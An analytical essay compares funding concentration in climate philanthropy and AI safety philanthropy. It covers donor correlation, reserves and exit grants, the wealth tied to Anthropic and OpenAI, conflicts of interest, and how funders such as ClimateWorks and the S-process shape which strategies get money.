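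But the total is so large that losing a specialist funder would barely change it. If a foundation that spent $50 million a year on one kind of advocacy closed, total foundation giving would fall by less than 1 per cent. ClimateWorks added about six times that $50 million when it revised its estimate for 2021. Small areas can also change much faster than the total. Foundation funding for food and agriculture in Africa rose from $30 million in 2023 to nearly $80 million in 2024, while mitigation funding as a whole grew by 30 per cent. An equally rapid fall elsewhere would be just as hard to see from the total. Menon and Dooley say fuller data for 2025 will show how far funders' priorities shifted between regions, sectors and strategies.

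Some losses don't appear in the total. Catalyst's capital was largely meant for investment, and the Department of Energy's awards were public money, so a count of foundation grants would miss most of both. New gifts can also hide losses. MacKenzie Scott's large unrestricted gifts to environmental groups could easily offset Breakthrough's cuts in the total without paying for any experts on energy innovation policy.

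Founders Pledge's spending in the United States shows how groups rescued by a new donor can come to depend on it. Founders Pledge estimates that all right-of-centre groups working on climate and clean energy received about $30 million a year as of late 2024. In 2025 it committed $22.8 million to this area through DEPLOY/US, to be spent over several years, which is about three-quarters of the earlier annual total. These groups are better funded than before, but they would be in serious trouble if Founders Pledge withdrew its funding, even though total climate giving would barely change.

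The same thing has happened in AI safety. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, reaching a record total. But during that period Good Ventures was not paying for digital minds research and was restricting what it would fund in right-of-centre AI policy, so the increase did little to help groups in those areas.

### Slow money and money with an end date

A donor can also leave a field short by paying out a large pledge slowly. Bezos promised in 2020 to give away $10 billion by 2030, but his fund had granted only about $2.4 billion by late September 2026 (Lake, 2026, *Jeff Bezos is giving $25 million to protect the Pacific*). At its recent pace of roughly $290 million a year, the fund would have given only about $3.6 billion by the end of 2030. To meet the deadline, it would have to give about $1.9 billion a year for the next four years, more than six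 times that pace.

The fund is still making large grants. In November 2026 it announced more than $100 million for the Amazon rainforest (see Lake 2026, *Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030*). Earlier in the year it put $34 million towards new clothing materials. Even if the fund catches up with its pledge, a group that campaigns for clean electricity might receive little of its money.

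If the Bezos Earth Fund caught up by giving $1.9 billion a year while other foundations gave $5.8 billion, it would supply a quarter of the total. If it then stopped, the others would have to give a third more to replace its money, compared with 5 per cent more if it had stayed at its recent pace. Meeting the deadline this way would get far more money to climate groups, but many of them might hire staff whom no one could pay after 2030. Grants that continued for some years beyond the deadline would make the drop in funding more gradual.

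Other donors may also plan around money that never arrives. Open Philanthropy had expected FTX eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Berger writes that this expectation lowered Open Philanthropy's standard for grants, which helps explain why it funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. After FTX collapsed, the venue no longer met the standard, and Open Philanthropy asked its owner, Effective Ventures, to sell it. Berger doesn't regard such a reversal as a mistake in itself. He argues that if a donor's expected funding halves and all its past grants still look worthwhile, it was previously spending too cautiously.

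Moskovitz and Tuna, who hold the largest fortune in AI safety philanthropy, also expected to give away nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes, Karnofsky wrote in 2022. In 2025, Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that their giving was approaching the pace this required. A planned exit like this gives the field many years to find other donors, whereas FTX's grantees had a few days' warning at most.

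### Reserves, multi-year grants and exit grants

Reserves are the simplest protection for a grantee, and they last longer if its funding is spread across several donors. If a group has enough money to cover m months of its full budget and loses a donor who supplied a share d of that budget, it can continue at the same size for m/d months. With six months of reserves, a group can last seven and a half months after losing 80 per cent of its budget, or 15 months after losing 40 per cent.

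Six months of reserves would have been enough for a group to wait for Founders Pledge's emergency grant or for Open Philanthropy to finish its pause, but not for a digital minds group to wait for Good Ventures to return. Reserves are also expensive for a young field. If every AI safety group kept six months of spending in the bank, around half a year of the field's philanthropy, or more than $900 million in 2026, would not be funding research.

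A shared emergency fund could be smaller than the separate reserves it replaced, because groups rarely all lose their donors at once. It would work well in climate philanthropy, where one foundation's exit usually affects only some groups. AI safety needs this kind of insurance most, but it would be hardest to provide there. If Good Ventures left, most of the field would need help at the same time, and a fund designed for occasional losses would soon run out.

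Ordinary reserves gave limited protection against FTX's bankruptcy, because some groups' savings had come from FTX. In the discussion of Open Philanthropy's call for applications, one participant suggested that Open Philanthropy offer grantees a guarantee against having to repay their grants, which might cost much less than replacing all the money. Another pointed out that insurance could encourage lawsuits, since people are more willing to sue when an insurer can pay. Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to offer such a guarantee.

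Multi-year grants give grantees time to adjust when a donor leaves, without requiring them to build up savings. Suppose a donor makes three-year grants and a third of them end each year. If it stops making new ones, its grantees will have an average of 18 months of funding left. Open Philanthropy's pause in 2022 did less damage than it might have because the organisation kept its existing commitments. But multi-year grants offer little protection if the donor can't pay, as FTX's grantees discovered. They also make it harder for donors to respond when better projects appear or a grantee performs badly. Menon and Dooley want climate funding to be more durable and flexible, but they say funders label unrestricted grants so inconsistently that nobody can measure how much flexible money there is.

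An exit grant is a final payment that gives a grantee time to look for other donors or close in an orderly way. One reader of Karnofsky's 2022 post proposed three months of support for FTX's former grantees, arguing that funding weaker projects for another year would take money from better ones. The reader conceded that abandoning people too abruptly might discourage others from starting organisations. Three months of support for a grantee that receives $2 million a year costs $500,000, which a solvent donor can afford. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan when it ended their support.

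Donors can also agree on exit terms with a grantee when they make a grant. Before helping to buy Wytham Abbey, Open Philanthropy agreed with Effective Ventures that it would ask for the venue to be sold if it proved not to be cost-effective. The proceeds were to pay for Effective Ventures' running costs and other projects. Such an arrangement is harder to apply to a research group, which usually has little to sell.

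Other donors can replace lost funding sooner if they know which work has lost it. Several people asked Good Ventures for a list of the areas it was leaving, and one reader of Karnofsky's 2023 post asked Open Philanthropy to publish its ranking of past grants so that other funders could fill the gaps. Others objected that people would take a judgement on one grant as a judgement on the whole organisation, and that disputes over the rankings would take up staff time. Representatives of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone nevertheless offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their organisations' rankings, and the Rethink Priorities representative was willing even if its ranking was poor.

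## Where the donors' wealth comes from

A field with several large donors can still lose much of its funding at once if those donors own similar assets. In 2022, AI safety groups lost FTX's money, and falling share prices shrank the fortune behind Open Philanthropy. The Herfindahl index doesn't measure this risk, because its value is the same whether two donors hold stock in one company or have unrelated wealth.

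### What AI safety donors own

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now called Meta, and later co-founded Asana, a work-management software company. Good Ventures has since moved most of its money into other assets. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 lists $5.86 billion in assets, including $38 million of Asana stock and no Meta stock. The foundation received $1.91 billion in gifts that year and sold $2.01 billion of listed securities. For tax purposes, gains are measured from the price the original owner paid, and the foundation's gains on all sales came to $1.81 billion. Its own accounts value gifts on the day they arrive and show a gain of only $7 million, so it evidently sold most of the donated shares soon after receiving them.

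Much of what the foundation bought or kept still depended on AI. Microsoft, Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Google's parent company Alphabet and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, accounted for $1.11 billion of its $2.41 billion in stock. It held another $279 million in nine other companies that make chips, chipmaking equipment or chip-design software. These holdings made up 58 per cent of its stock and 24 per cent of its total assets, so if their prices had halved, the foundation would have lost about 12 per cent of its assets. Its holdings may have changed substantially since.

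Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If that nonprofit still holds the shares, the couple's future giving depends partly on Anthropic's share price.

After Skype, Tallinn invested in the AI company DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. He also owns cryptocurrency. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he promised to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at its lowest price that year, so a crash in ether would have lowered his minimum. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the network that ether runs on, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. The value of a one-off gift like Buterin's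 depends on the market only until the recipient sells it.

FTX's wealth also overlapped with that of today's donors through Anthropic. FTX invested $500 million in the company, and FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the stake for $884 million to help repay customers, according to Fortune (2025).

Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. That is many times Good Ventures' total assets. The foundation can't sell much of the stake without giving up part of its influence over the company.

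Anthropic's founders and staff could become an even larger group of donors. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with more shares. Other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that the company disclosed a large non-cash expense for this giving to prospective investors.

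Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share, and the US Treasury secretary said at least one co-founder would soon give to a government savings programme for children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The value of the promises also changes fast. Earlier in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, about a third of its value at the listing. Anthropic's valuation had risen from $4.1 billion in spring 2023 to $350 billion by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If the valuation fell back to $350 billion, the pledge would be worth about $26 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring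 2027, so they can do little to protect their planned gifts if the share price falls before then.

### What climate donors own

Climate donors' fortunes come from a wider range of businesses. Bezos's wealth is mostly in Amazon shares, and MacKenzie Scott's also came from Amazon. Bloomberg owns most of Bloomberg LP, a private company that sells financial data and news to banks and investors, largely by subscription. Gates built his fortune at Microsoft but has spread it across many other investments. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's former chief executive, still owns a very large stake in the company.

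The Hewlett and Packard foundations also began with shares in a single company, but both now have diversified endowments. Hedge funds are another source of donors' wealth. The Simons family's money comes from Renaissance Technologies, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation's comes from Chris Hohn's fund, TCI. Some hedge funds make money when share prices fall, but many lose money too.

Yet several of the newer climate fortunes are linked to AI. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the two companies' expected stakes in Anthropic after its listing. If Anthropic were valued at $1.5 trillion, Amazon's stake would be worth about $220 billion and Google's about $205 billion. Sergey Brin, another climate donor, co-founded Google, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A collapse in AI valuations would therefore hurt Bezos, Scott,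 Brin and Ballmer as well as the AI safety donors. It would probably hurt them less than Anthropic's founders, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have large businesses that don't depend on AI.

Even an endowment that holds hundreds of stocks can lose heavily when shares in a few of the largest technology companies crash, because those companies make up a big part of the share indexes that many endowments follow.

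### Correlation and the spread of total giving

To see how much shared holdings matter, suppose each donor's annual giving has a standard deviation of d percent of its average, and any two donors' giving has a correlation of c. Their giving varies independently if c is 0 and rises and falls in step if c is 1.

The variance of the field's total giving has two parts. Each donor contributes d² times the square of its share, and these contributions add up to d²H. Each pair of different donors also contributes cd² times the product of their shares, counted once in each order. Since all the shares add up to 1, the products for different donors add up to 1 − H. The square root of the whole variance gives the spread of total giving:

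spread = d × √(H + (1 − H)c)

In the table, d is 40 per cent. An H of 0.43 lies between the estimates for AI safety in 2025 and 2026, and an H of 0.04 is within the range for US climate giving in 2014–2018. The values of d and c are illustrative, because neither field has enough published data to estimate them.

| H | Effective donors | Spread if c = 0.2 | Spread if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 2.3 | 30% | 35% |
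| 0.04 | 25 | 19% | 31% |

If yearly giving follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35 per cent of the average, it falls at least 35 per cent below that average in about one year in six.

The correlation between donors' fortunes can matter more than the number of donors. At a correlation of 0.6, going from 2.3 to 25 effective donors reduces the spread only from 35 to 31 per cent, and adding more donors hardly helps because the spread can't fall below d × √c. With 25 effective donors and a correlation of 0.2, the spread is 19 per cent. Adding donors reduces the spread much more when their fortunes are less correlated.

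New donors could make a field's income less stable. If hundreds of Anthropic employees started giving to AI safety, bringing H down to 0.04, but their shared holdings raised the typical correlation to 0.9, the spread would be 38 per cent. That is slightly more than with 2.3 effective donors and a correlation of 0.6. AI safety groups would have far more money in most years, but they would take a greater risk if they hired on the assumption that it would continue.

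Donors can also reduce the spread by diversifying their own wealth. If each donor's d fell from 40 to 20 per cent, a field with an H of 0.43 and a correlation of 0.6 would have a spread of 18 per cent, slightly below the best case in the table. Two or three donors with diversified wealth can therefore provide steadier funding than 25 donors with volatile fortunes.

The formula assumes that every donor has the same d and every pair has the same c, which is unrealistic. Tallinn's holdings in start-ups and cryptocurrency are probably much more volatile than Hewlett's endowment. Investments that normally move separately also tend to fall together in a financial crisis, so c may be highest when grantees most need other donors.

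### How closely giving follows wealth

Giving usually changes less than wealth from year to year, and sometimes moves in the opposite direction. According to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, Good Ventures' assets grew by 35 per cent to $7.94 billion in 2024, while its expenses fell from $423 million to $377 million. Because d in the formula measures variation in giving, it can be well below the volatility of a donor's investments.

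US private foundations must generally distribute about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year, but they can choose to distribute more. Good Ventures had to distribute $197 million in the year to June 2023 but counted $338 million towards the requirement, so it could have lost a large part of its assets without having to cut its giving. At that pace, its assets would have lasted 17 years even with no investment returns. It has since increased its giving substantially, which leaves it less able to absorb losses unless its assets have grown just as fast.

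The OpenAI Foundation could absorb a larger fall in the value of its holdings. It plans to make $1 billion of grants over a year, less than 1 per cent of what its stake in OpenAI was worth in October 2025. If the stake lost 90 per cent of its value, the remaining $13 billion would fund grants at that rate for thirteen years. The foundation would still need to turn some shares into cash, and it might become more cautious long before the money ran out.

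Many endowments also base their spending on an average of several years' values. If a foundation spends 5 per cent of its average value over three years, and its $1 billion endowment halves and stays there, its budget falls from $50 million to $42 million in the first year, $33 million in the second and $25 million in the third. Its grantees have time to look for other donors, but they eventually face the full cut. Lost wealth affected grantees when Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants after the 2022 market fall.

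AI safety donors may also have a reason to hold AI shares, a strategy investors call mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, safety work becomes more urgent and the shares may rise, so donors have more money when they most need it. If AI disappoints, they lose money but may also need less. But share prices can fall because of high interest rates or fierce competition while AI systems keep improving, which would leave safety groups with less money and just as much work.

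### Scrutinising the source of the money

A donor with Anthropic shares has a financial interest in a company that many AI safety groups scrutinise. Promising the shares to charity doesn't remove that interest. If a new law cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, the shares its founders have pledged would lose $1.1 billion in value, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. A founder could oppose the law only to protect the charities' funding. The founders would also keep about $28 billion in shares.

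Some people in AI safety fear that donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic will favour technical research useful to AI companies over campaigns for strict regulation or a pause in AI development. This could happen without donors suppressing anything, because employees who believe in their company's approach will naturally find similar approaches more promising, and applicants may adjust their plans to suit these donors.

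But thousands of employees won't all agree, and some may fund their employer's critics, just as drug company employees sometimes support groups that criticise their industry. They also understand the technology better than most donors do. Even so, they hear the same arguments at work, own the same shares and may hire the same advisers, so a mild shared bias could affect a lot of money.

Having donors with shares in rival companies would make it easier to fund criticism of a single company. A group that finds a flaw in OpenAI's models could seek money from Anthropic's founders, and one that criticises Anthropic could approach the OpenAI Foundation. But a group campaigning for a law that would lower both companies' profits would still need money from elsewhere. Good Ventures and Tallinn are only a partial alternative, because both have had ties to Anthropic.

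Personal ties add to the financial ones. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, and his wife is now its president. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes, along with the OpenAI Foundation. In the same article, Berger gives a reason for philanthropy to fund safeguards on AI companies: "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Money from AI shares can fund such safeguards only if grantmakers are free to displease the companies.

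### The safeguards donors describe

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to list relationships and financial interests that could affect their judgement, and to update the list at least once a year. Depending on how serious a conflict is, Coefficient's lawyers may recommend telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list or trade on confidential information, and Coefficient generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

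These rules could stop a grantmaker from favouring a friend or a personal investment, but they apply only to Coefficient's staff, not to the donors the staff advise. A grantmaker with no AI shares could still hesitate to recommend a harsh critic of Anthropic to a client whose fortune depends on the company. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their Anthropic stake only partly solves the problem on the donors' side. They no longer profit personally, but a nonprofit that keeps the shares will have more to give if Anthropic prospers.

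Anthropic has a stricter rule for part of its own governance. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" that can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. AI safety donors could similarly fund an independent body whose members own no AI shares, and let it make the final decisions on grants that concern the donors' own companies.

The founders can give away most of their ordinary shares and still outvote all the other shareholders on most matters, because their votes come from a single special share with no economic value and 50.1 per cent of the voting power in general shareholder decisions. However, the trust chooses most of the board.

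The most direct safeguard is for charities to sell donated shares quickly, which also reduces the correlation between donors. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that people who donate shares can deduct their full market value and avoid tax on the gains. A private foundation that then sells the shares pays only 1.39 per cent tax on its net investment income, so it has little tax reason to keep them. Some members of Congress object to the lost revenue, and Congress could make such gifts less attractive, which would affect many AI donors at once.

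A charity that sells its shares gives up any later gains. Anthropic was worth more than 350 times as much at its listing as in spring 2023, so a charity that sold its shares that spring would have missed an enormous gain. Suddenly selling many billions of dollars' worth of shares could also push the price down. But a charity can sell gradually, as its needs and the market allow, and it doesn't need to own AI shares for its grants to be useful.

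### Climate donors' business interests

Climate donors have conflicts of interest too. Amazon's delivery vans and data centres use a lot of energy, so strict rules on their emissions could reduce Bezos's wealth. A group that campaigns against new gas-fired data centres may hesitate to criticise Amazon while applying to the Bezos Earth Fund. The same problem could arise with money from Google or Microsoft shares, and the rapid growth of AI makes it more serious.

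Other business interests align with cutting emissions. Gates founded the nuclear company TerraPower and has invested in many other clean-energy businesses, some of which could benefit from the policies that Breakthrough Energy promoted. These investments could lead him to favour new technology over cheaper options such as using less energy, but his companies still depend on the world moving away from fossil fuels. Bloomberg LP had little to lose from Bloomberg's campaign to close coal plants, since few customers buy its data because of an interest in coal.

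Fortunes made in oil help fund the move away from oil, which is the closest climate equivalent to fortunes made in AI funding scrutiny of AI companies. John D. Rockefeller created the Rockefeller Foundation, now a large climate donor, with wealth from Standard Oil. The foundation committed to selling its fossil fuel investments only in 2020, more than a century later. AI safety donors who want similar independence from the industry will have to sell their AI shares much sooner, while those shares still make up most of their wealth.

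## Whether more donors have meant more strategies

Strategic diversity is the spread of a field's money over different approaches to its problem. The Herfindahl index can measure it by using each approach's share of the money instead of each donor's. Suppose four equal donors each put 70 per cent of their grants into lobbying and 30 per cent into research. The field has four effective donors but only 1.7 effective strategies. A single donor who divided their grants equally among four approaches would give the field four effective strategies. More donors therefore bring more strategies only if they divide their money differently. In climate philanthropy, several large foundations at first agreed to fund the same strategy.

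### One plan for many climate donors

Six foundations, including Hewlett, Packard and Energy Foundation, sponsored *Design to Win* (2007), California Environmental Associates' plan for where climate donors should put their money. The consultants took advice from more than 150 experts and concluded that the world had to cut annual greenhouse gas emissions by at least 30 billion tons by 2030. They chose measures by comparing costs, looking for ways to prevent long-lived sources of pollution such as new coal plants, and concentrating on the United States, the European Union, China, India and tropical forests. The chosen measures could provide about 11 billion tons of the cut. The consultants wanted donors to add about $600 million a year to the $200 million already going to climate work.

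The plan covered power, industry, buildings, transport and forests. It backed wind, solar, energy efficiency and carbon capture, which stores emissions underground, but set aside nuclear power as "polarizing". Its political strategy was much narrower, and the top priority was a legal cap on carbon emissions with a market in permits, known in the United States as cap-and-trade. Larry Kramer, who became president of the Hewlett Foundation in 2012, said in Devex's *Hewlett Foundation's outgoing chief reflects on social justice legacy* that the founders of ClimateWorks had assumed governments were ready to act and just needed technical help.

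Hewlett, Packard and McKnight committed $1 billion in 2008 to create ClimateWorks. Half came from Hewlett, and Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics* calls this $500 million commitment the largest single grant in the foundation's history. ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mainly to turn the plan into a detailed strategy. McKinsey estimated possible emission cuts for each of the 30 squares in a grid of six regions and five economic sectors, which staff called the "Sudoku", according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020).

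Energy Foundation, which three foundations set up in 1991 to pool their grants, was the main channel for US work. By early 2018 ClimateWorks had taken in $1.3 billion since 2008 and Energy Foundation $940 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change*. The sums overlap because ClimateWorks passed some of its money to Energy Foundation.

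Pooling saved grantees from pitching to several funders and helped the funders avoid duplicating each other's work. It also concentrated the money in a few groups. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, reports that 25 organisations received more than half of the more than $368 million that the plan's allies distributed between 2008 and 2011. Almost all were national groups of lawyers and policy experts who negotiated with politicians and industry.

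The plan's two biggest bets failed. The 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen ended without a binding agreement, and in 2010 the US cap-and-trade bill died in the Senate without a vote. Gayle Peterson, who wrote a case study of ClimateWorks for Hewlett and Packard, called it "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". She found that ClimateWorks was unreceptive to feedback and had failed to attract other funders. One person she interviewed called the consultants' framework a "straitjacket", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022). McKnight stopped giving after four years, upset that it had no board seat and no way to contribute its expertise in building diverse networks.

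The bill might have failed whatever the foundations did, since well-funded conservative groups were campaigning against it. Concentrating on one bill can be sensible when a legislature seems close to acting. But the foundations all relied on the same assumption about governments, so they had little other work under way when that assumption proved wrong.

### What foundations funded after 2010

Nisbet, a communications professor at Northeastern University, classified 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made for US climate and energy work between 2011 and 2015. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*, he avoided double counting by leaving out the foundations' grants to regrantors. Energy Foundation gave the most, 17 per cent of the total, and the top four funders together gave 52 per cent. Nisbet's totals for each foundation imply about 11 effective funders.

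Nisbet divided the grants into ten categories. Communication, media and public campaigns received 27 per cent of the money, renewable energy and efficiency 25 per cent, and work to limit fossil fuels 12 per cent. The effective number of strategies is 6.3, though that number depends on how finely he divided the grants.

Other low-carbon technologies received less than 2 per cent, most of it for making natural gas cleaner and safer. Carbon capture received $1.3 million. No grant promoted nuclear power, which supplied about a fifth of US electricity, and the Park Foundation gave $175,000 to oppose it. If each of the 19 foundations had independently had a 20 per cent chance of funding pro-nuclear work, there would have been only a 1.4 per cent chance (0.8¹⁹) that none did. The foundations therefore probably shared a prejudice against funding such work or a reason not to. For example, they could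 all have concluded that grants would achieve little in such an expensive industry.

*Design to Win* can't fully explain these gaps. It urged donors to speed up carbon capture, yet they gave almost nothing to that work in the United States. The foundations evidently shared a preference for a narrower set of approaches than their common plan recommended.

Nisbet also found that grants for a carbon tax or cap-and-trade had almost disappeared, at about $740,000 over five years, while money went to newer approaches: cities, local adaptation, closing coal plants and campaigns against gas drilling. Some of this change came from the foundations behind *Design to Win*, but Nisbet attributes much of it to smaller funders with other approaches. In his figures, each newer approach relied heavily on one or two of these smaller funders.

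| Approach, 2011–2015 | Total ($ million) | Leading funder | Leading funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing coal power | 42.2 | Bloomberg and MacArthur | 83% |
| Low-carbon cities and regional economies | 18.7 | Kresge | 69% |
| Local adaptation | 17.3 | Kresge | 66% |
| Restricting gas drilling ("fracking") | 6.8 | Schmidt Family Foundation | 48% |
| Fossil fuel divestment | 1.3 | Wallace Global Fund | 76% |

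The Wallace Global Fund gave less than 1 per cent of all the money in the sample but three-quarters of what went to the divestment campaign, which presses institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. This is good evidence that a small independent donor can add a strategy. Kresge was also able to pay for different work by choosing its own grants, even though it was one of the original allies of *Design to Win* and the third-largest funder in the sample.

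The sample may overstate the variety, because Nisbet included eight of the foundations for their unusual focus, approach or influence. Bloomberg's records covered only two of the five years, and the sample leaves out the Sea Change Foundation because it published too little information. Nisbet writes that 20 organisations received more than half the money, but the amounts he lists for them add up to 41 per cent.

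### Two critiques and the funders' replies

Gunther (2018), in *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change*, took Nisbet's findings as evidence of groupthink and asked why the funders had not also funded other strategies in case theirs failed. Gunther had the impression that more money had gone to grassroots groups, adaptation and bipartisan work since the 2016 election, though there was no data to prove it. Nisbet pointed to one sign of change, the $850,000 Hewlett had given since 2016 to a group working on energy policies that appeal to the centre-right, including advanced nuclear power.

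Nisbet repeated the argument in a 2019 essay, and two funders replied in *Climate Philanthropy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Jorgen Thomsen of the MacArthur Foundation, one of the 19 foundations Nisbet had studied, agreed that the world needed more than renewable energy and a carbon price, and supported carbon capture and safe nuclear power. But he rejected the idea that foundations could rival governments in setting the climate agenda. He cited a finding that fossil fuel producers, airlines and electric utilities had outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry ten to one on lobbying.

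Rachel Pritzker, whose Pritzker Innovation Fund was not in the sample, agreed that the field's set of tools was too narrow. But she disputed the explanation, saying that foundations often follow priorities their grantees have set. If she is right, adding donors may change little, because foundations that listen to the same large environmental groups will hear the same proposals.

In a 2022 report, Edouard Morena, a lecturer at the University of London Institute in Paris, accused many of the same funders of favouring an "elitist, supply-side, market-centred, technocratic and techno-friendly approach", as quoted in *Amid Calls for More Climate Philanthropy, Report Instead Asks for Greater Focus*. Morena wants them to support grassroots movements, hire people with organising experience and give more unrestricted, multi-year grants. Nisbet thinks the funders neglected useful technologies, whereas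 Morena thinks they rely too much on technology. Both could be right that the funding was narrow, but satisfying both would take several donors, or one willing to fund approaches whose supporters disagree.

Morena also describes how multiple donors can act as one. He called ClimateWorks and its allies "a very closed kind of network of funders" in which an applicant needs everyone's approval. This resembles Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, in which each additional judge reduces the number of good projects that get through. Kramer, who sat on the ClimateWorks board, told the same publication that nobody liked ClimateWorks' image as an insiders' club and that it was ending its support for long-affiliated groups. Charlotte Pera, then ClimateWorks' chief executive, rejected Morena's claim that its international strategy was built around US interests.

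### What newer climate donors added

The Bezos Earth Fund began by backing the field's established organisations. In 2020 Bezos planned to give $100 million to each of five big environmental groups and only $2 million each to a few environmental justice groups, which represent the communities most exposed to pollution. After pushback, the offers to two climate justice funds rose to $43 million each, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Earth Fund later hired Pera from ClimateWorks, and its chief executive came from one of ClimateWorks' grantees. So, at least at the start, this very large new donor shared several advisers and recipients with the older ones.

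Two heirs to the Rockefeller oil fortune pursued a different strategy with far less money. Their Equation Campaign, which began in 2021, supports groups led by Indigenous people and people of color that try to stop new drilling and pipelines. One of the heirs, Rebecca Lambert, argued that reducing demand for fossil fuels while ignoring supply was like using half a pair of scissors. Some of the campaign's grantees had never received a grant before.

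Since 2023, Founders Pledge's Climate Fund has worked through DEPLOY/US to strengthen right-of-centre climate groups, an approach that neither Morena nor the older foundations had emphasised. It does so because, as Founders Pledge's *Reducing climate damage* explains, climate progress "built entirely on Democratic support collapses when power shifts to the right". The fund's $22.8 million grant in 2025 covers innovation policy, permits for new energy projects, trade and the groups' core running costs. In Nisbet's sample, 19 foundations had spent about $2 million over five years on engaging conservatives and Republicans, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Founders Pledge's 2025 grant alone was more than eleven times that amount, although the categories differ slightly.

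Founders Pledge's grants also show why the number of donors can be a poor guide to the number of strategies. Its Climate Fund had 1,485 donors in 2025, but one research team chose the grants. The new strategy came from that team's judgement, which the donors trusted. A fund with the same team and a single rich donor could have made the same grant.

Worldwide giving in 2024 was spread fairly evenly across sectors but very unevenly across places. Clean electricity, the best-funded sector, received only 13 per cent of sector-specific giving, so the effective number of sectors was at least seven. But more than 70 per cent of the foundation money meant for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe, and Menon and Dooley report that the gap between them and other regions grew that year.

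Menon says the gap exists because foundations find it hard to vet organisations in unfamiliar countries, know few possible grantees there and face legal costs when they send money across borders. Some boards also restrict where their foundations can give. New American or European donors face the same obstacles, so adding them will not necessarily spread funding to more countries. Menon instead recommends investing in regional foundations that already have local staff and contacts.

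### How AI safety funders differ

AI safety has far fewer effective donors than climate philanthropy, but its main funders differ noticeably in what they support.

| Funder | Main AI safety interests | Limits on what it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical research, tests of AI systems, policy safeguards, training people | Good Ventures declined digital minds research and some right-of-centre policy work in 2024–2025 |
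| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Reducing the risk of human extinction, including through restrictions on AI | Small budget, and the donors make the final decisions |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice to large donors, plus its own funds for advanced AI and digital minds | Mostly finds projects itself and seeks clients who can give at least $1 million a year |
| Macroscopic | Misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare | Doesn't respond to most unsolicited proposals |

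Digital minds research is the clearest case of one funder supporting what another declined to fund. The subject did not disappear when Good Ventures, the largest donor, stopped funding it. Longview and Macroscopic both support it, though neither could quickly replace Good Ventures.

The table also shows that Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic all find most of their grants through their own research and contacts. A group with an unfamiliar strategy may have trouble getting them to consider it, even if one of them would have liked the idea. Coefficient does run open applications for training programmes and career changes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund invites applications for its main rounds and can pay up to about $400,000 between rounds through its "speculation grants".

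### How the S-process combines judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, the S-process, is meant to fund projects that at least one evaluator is enthusiastic about, even if the others are not. For each project, evaluators estimate the value of each extra dollar as a curve. The curves usually slope downwards, because a group's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its tenth $100,000. In simplified form, the software repeatedly takes each evaluator in turn and gives a small sum to the project that evaluator values most, given what each project has already received. The donor's own curves limit how much money each evaluator can direct.

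Suppose a donor with $100,000 is considering a research group and a campaign to pause AI development, and trusts two evaluators equally. The first evaluator gives the campaign 10 points per dollar and the research group 6. The second gives the campaign 0 and the research group 6.

| | Campaign | Research group |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator's score | 10 | 6 |
| Second evaluator's score | 0 | 6 |
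| Average score | 5 | 6 |
| Grant if the donor follows the average | $0 | $100,000 |
| Grant if each evaluator directs half | $50,000 | $50,000 |

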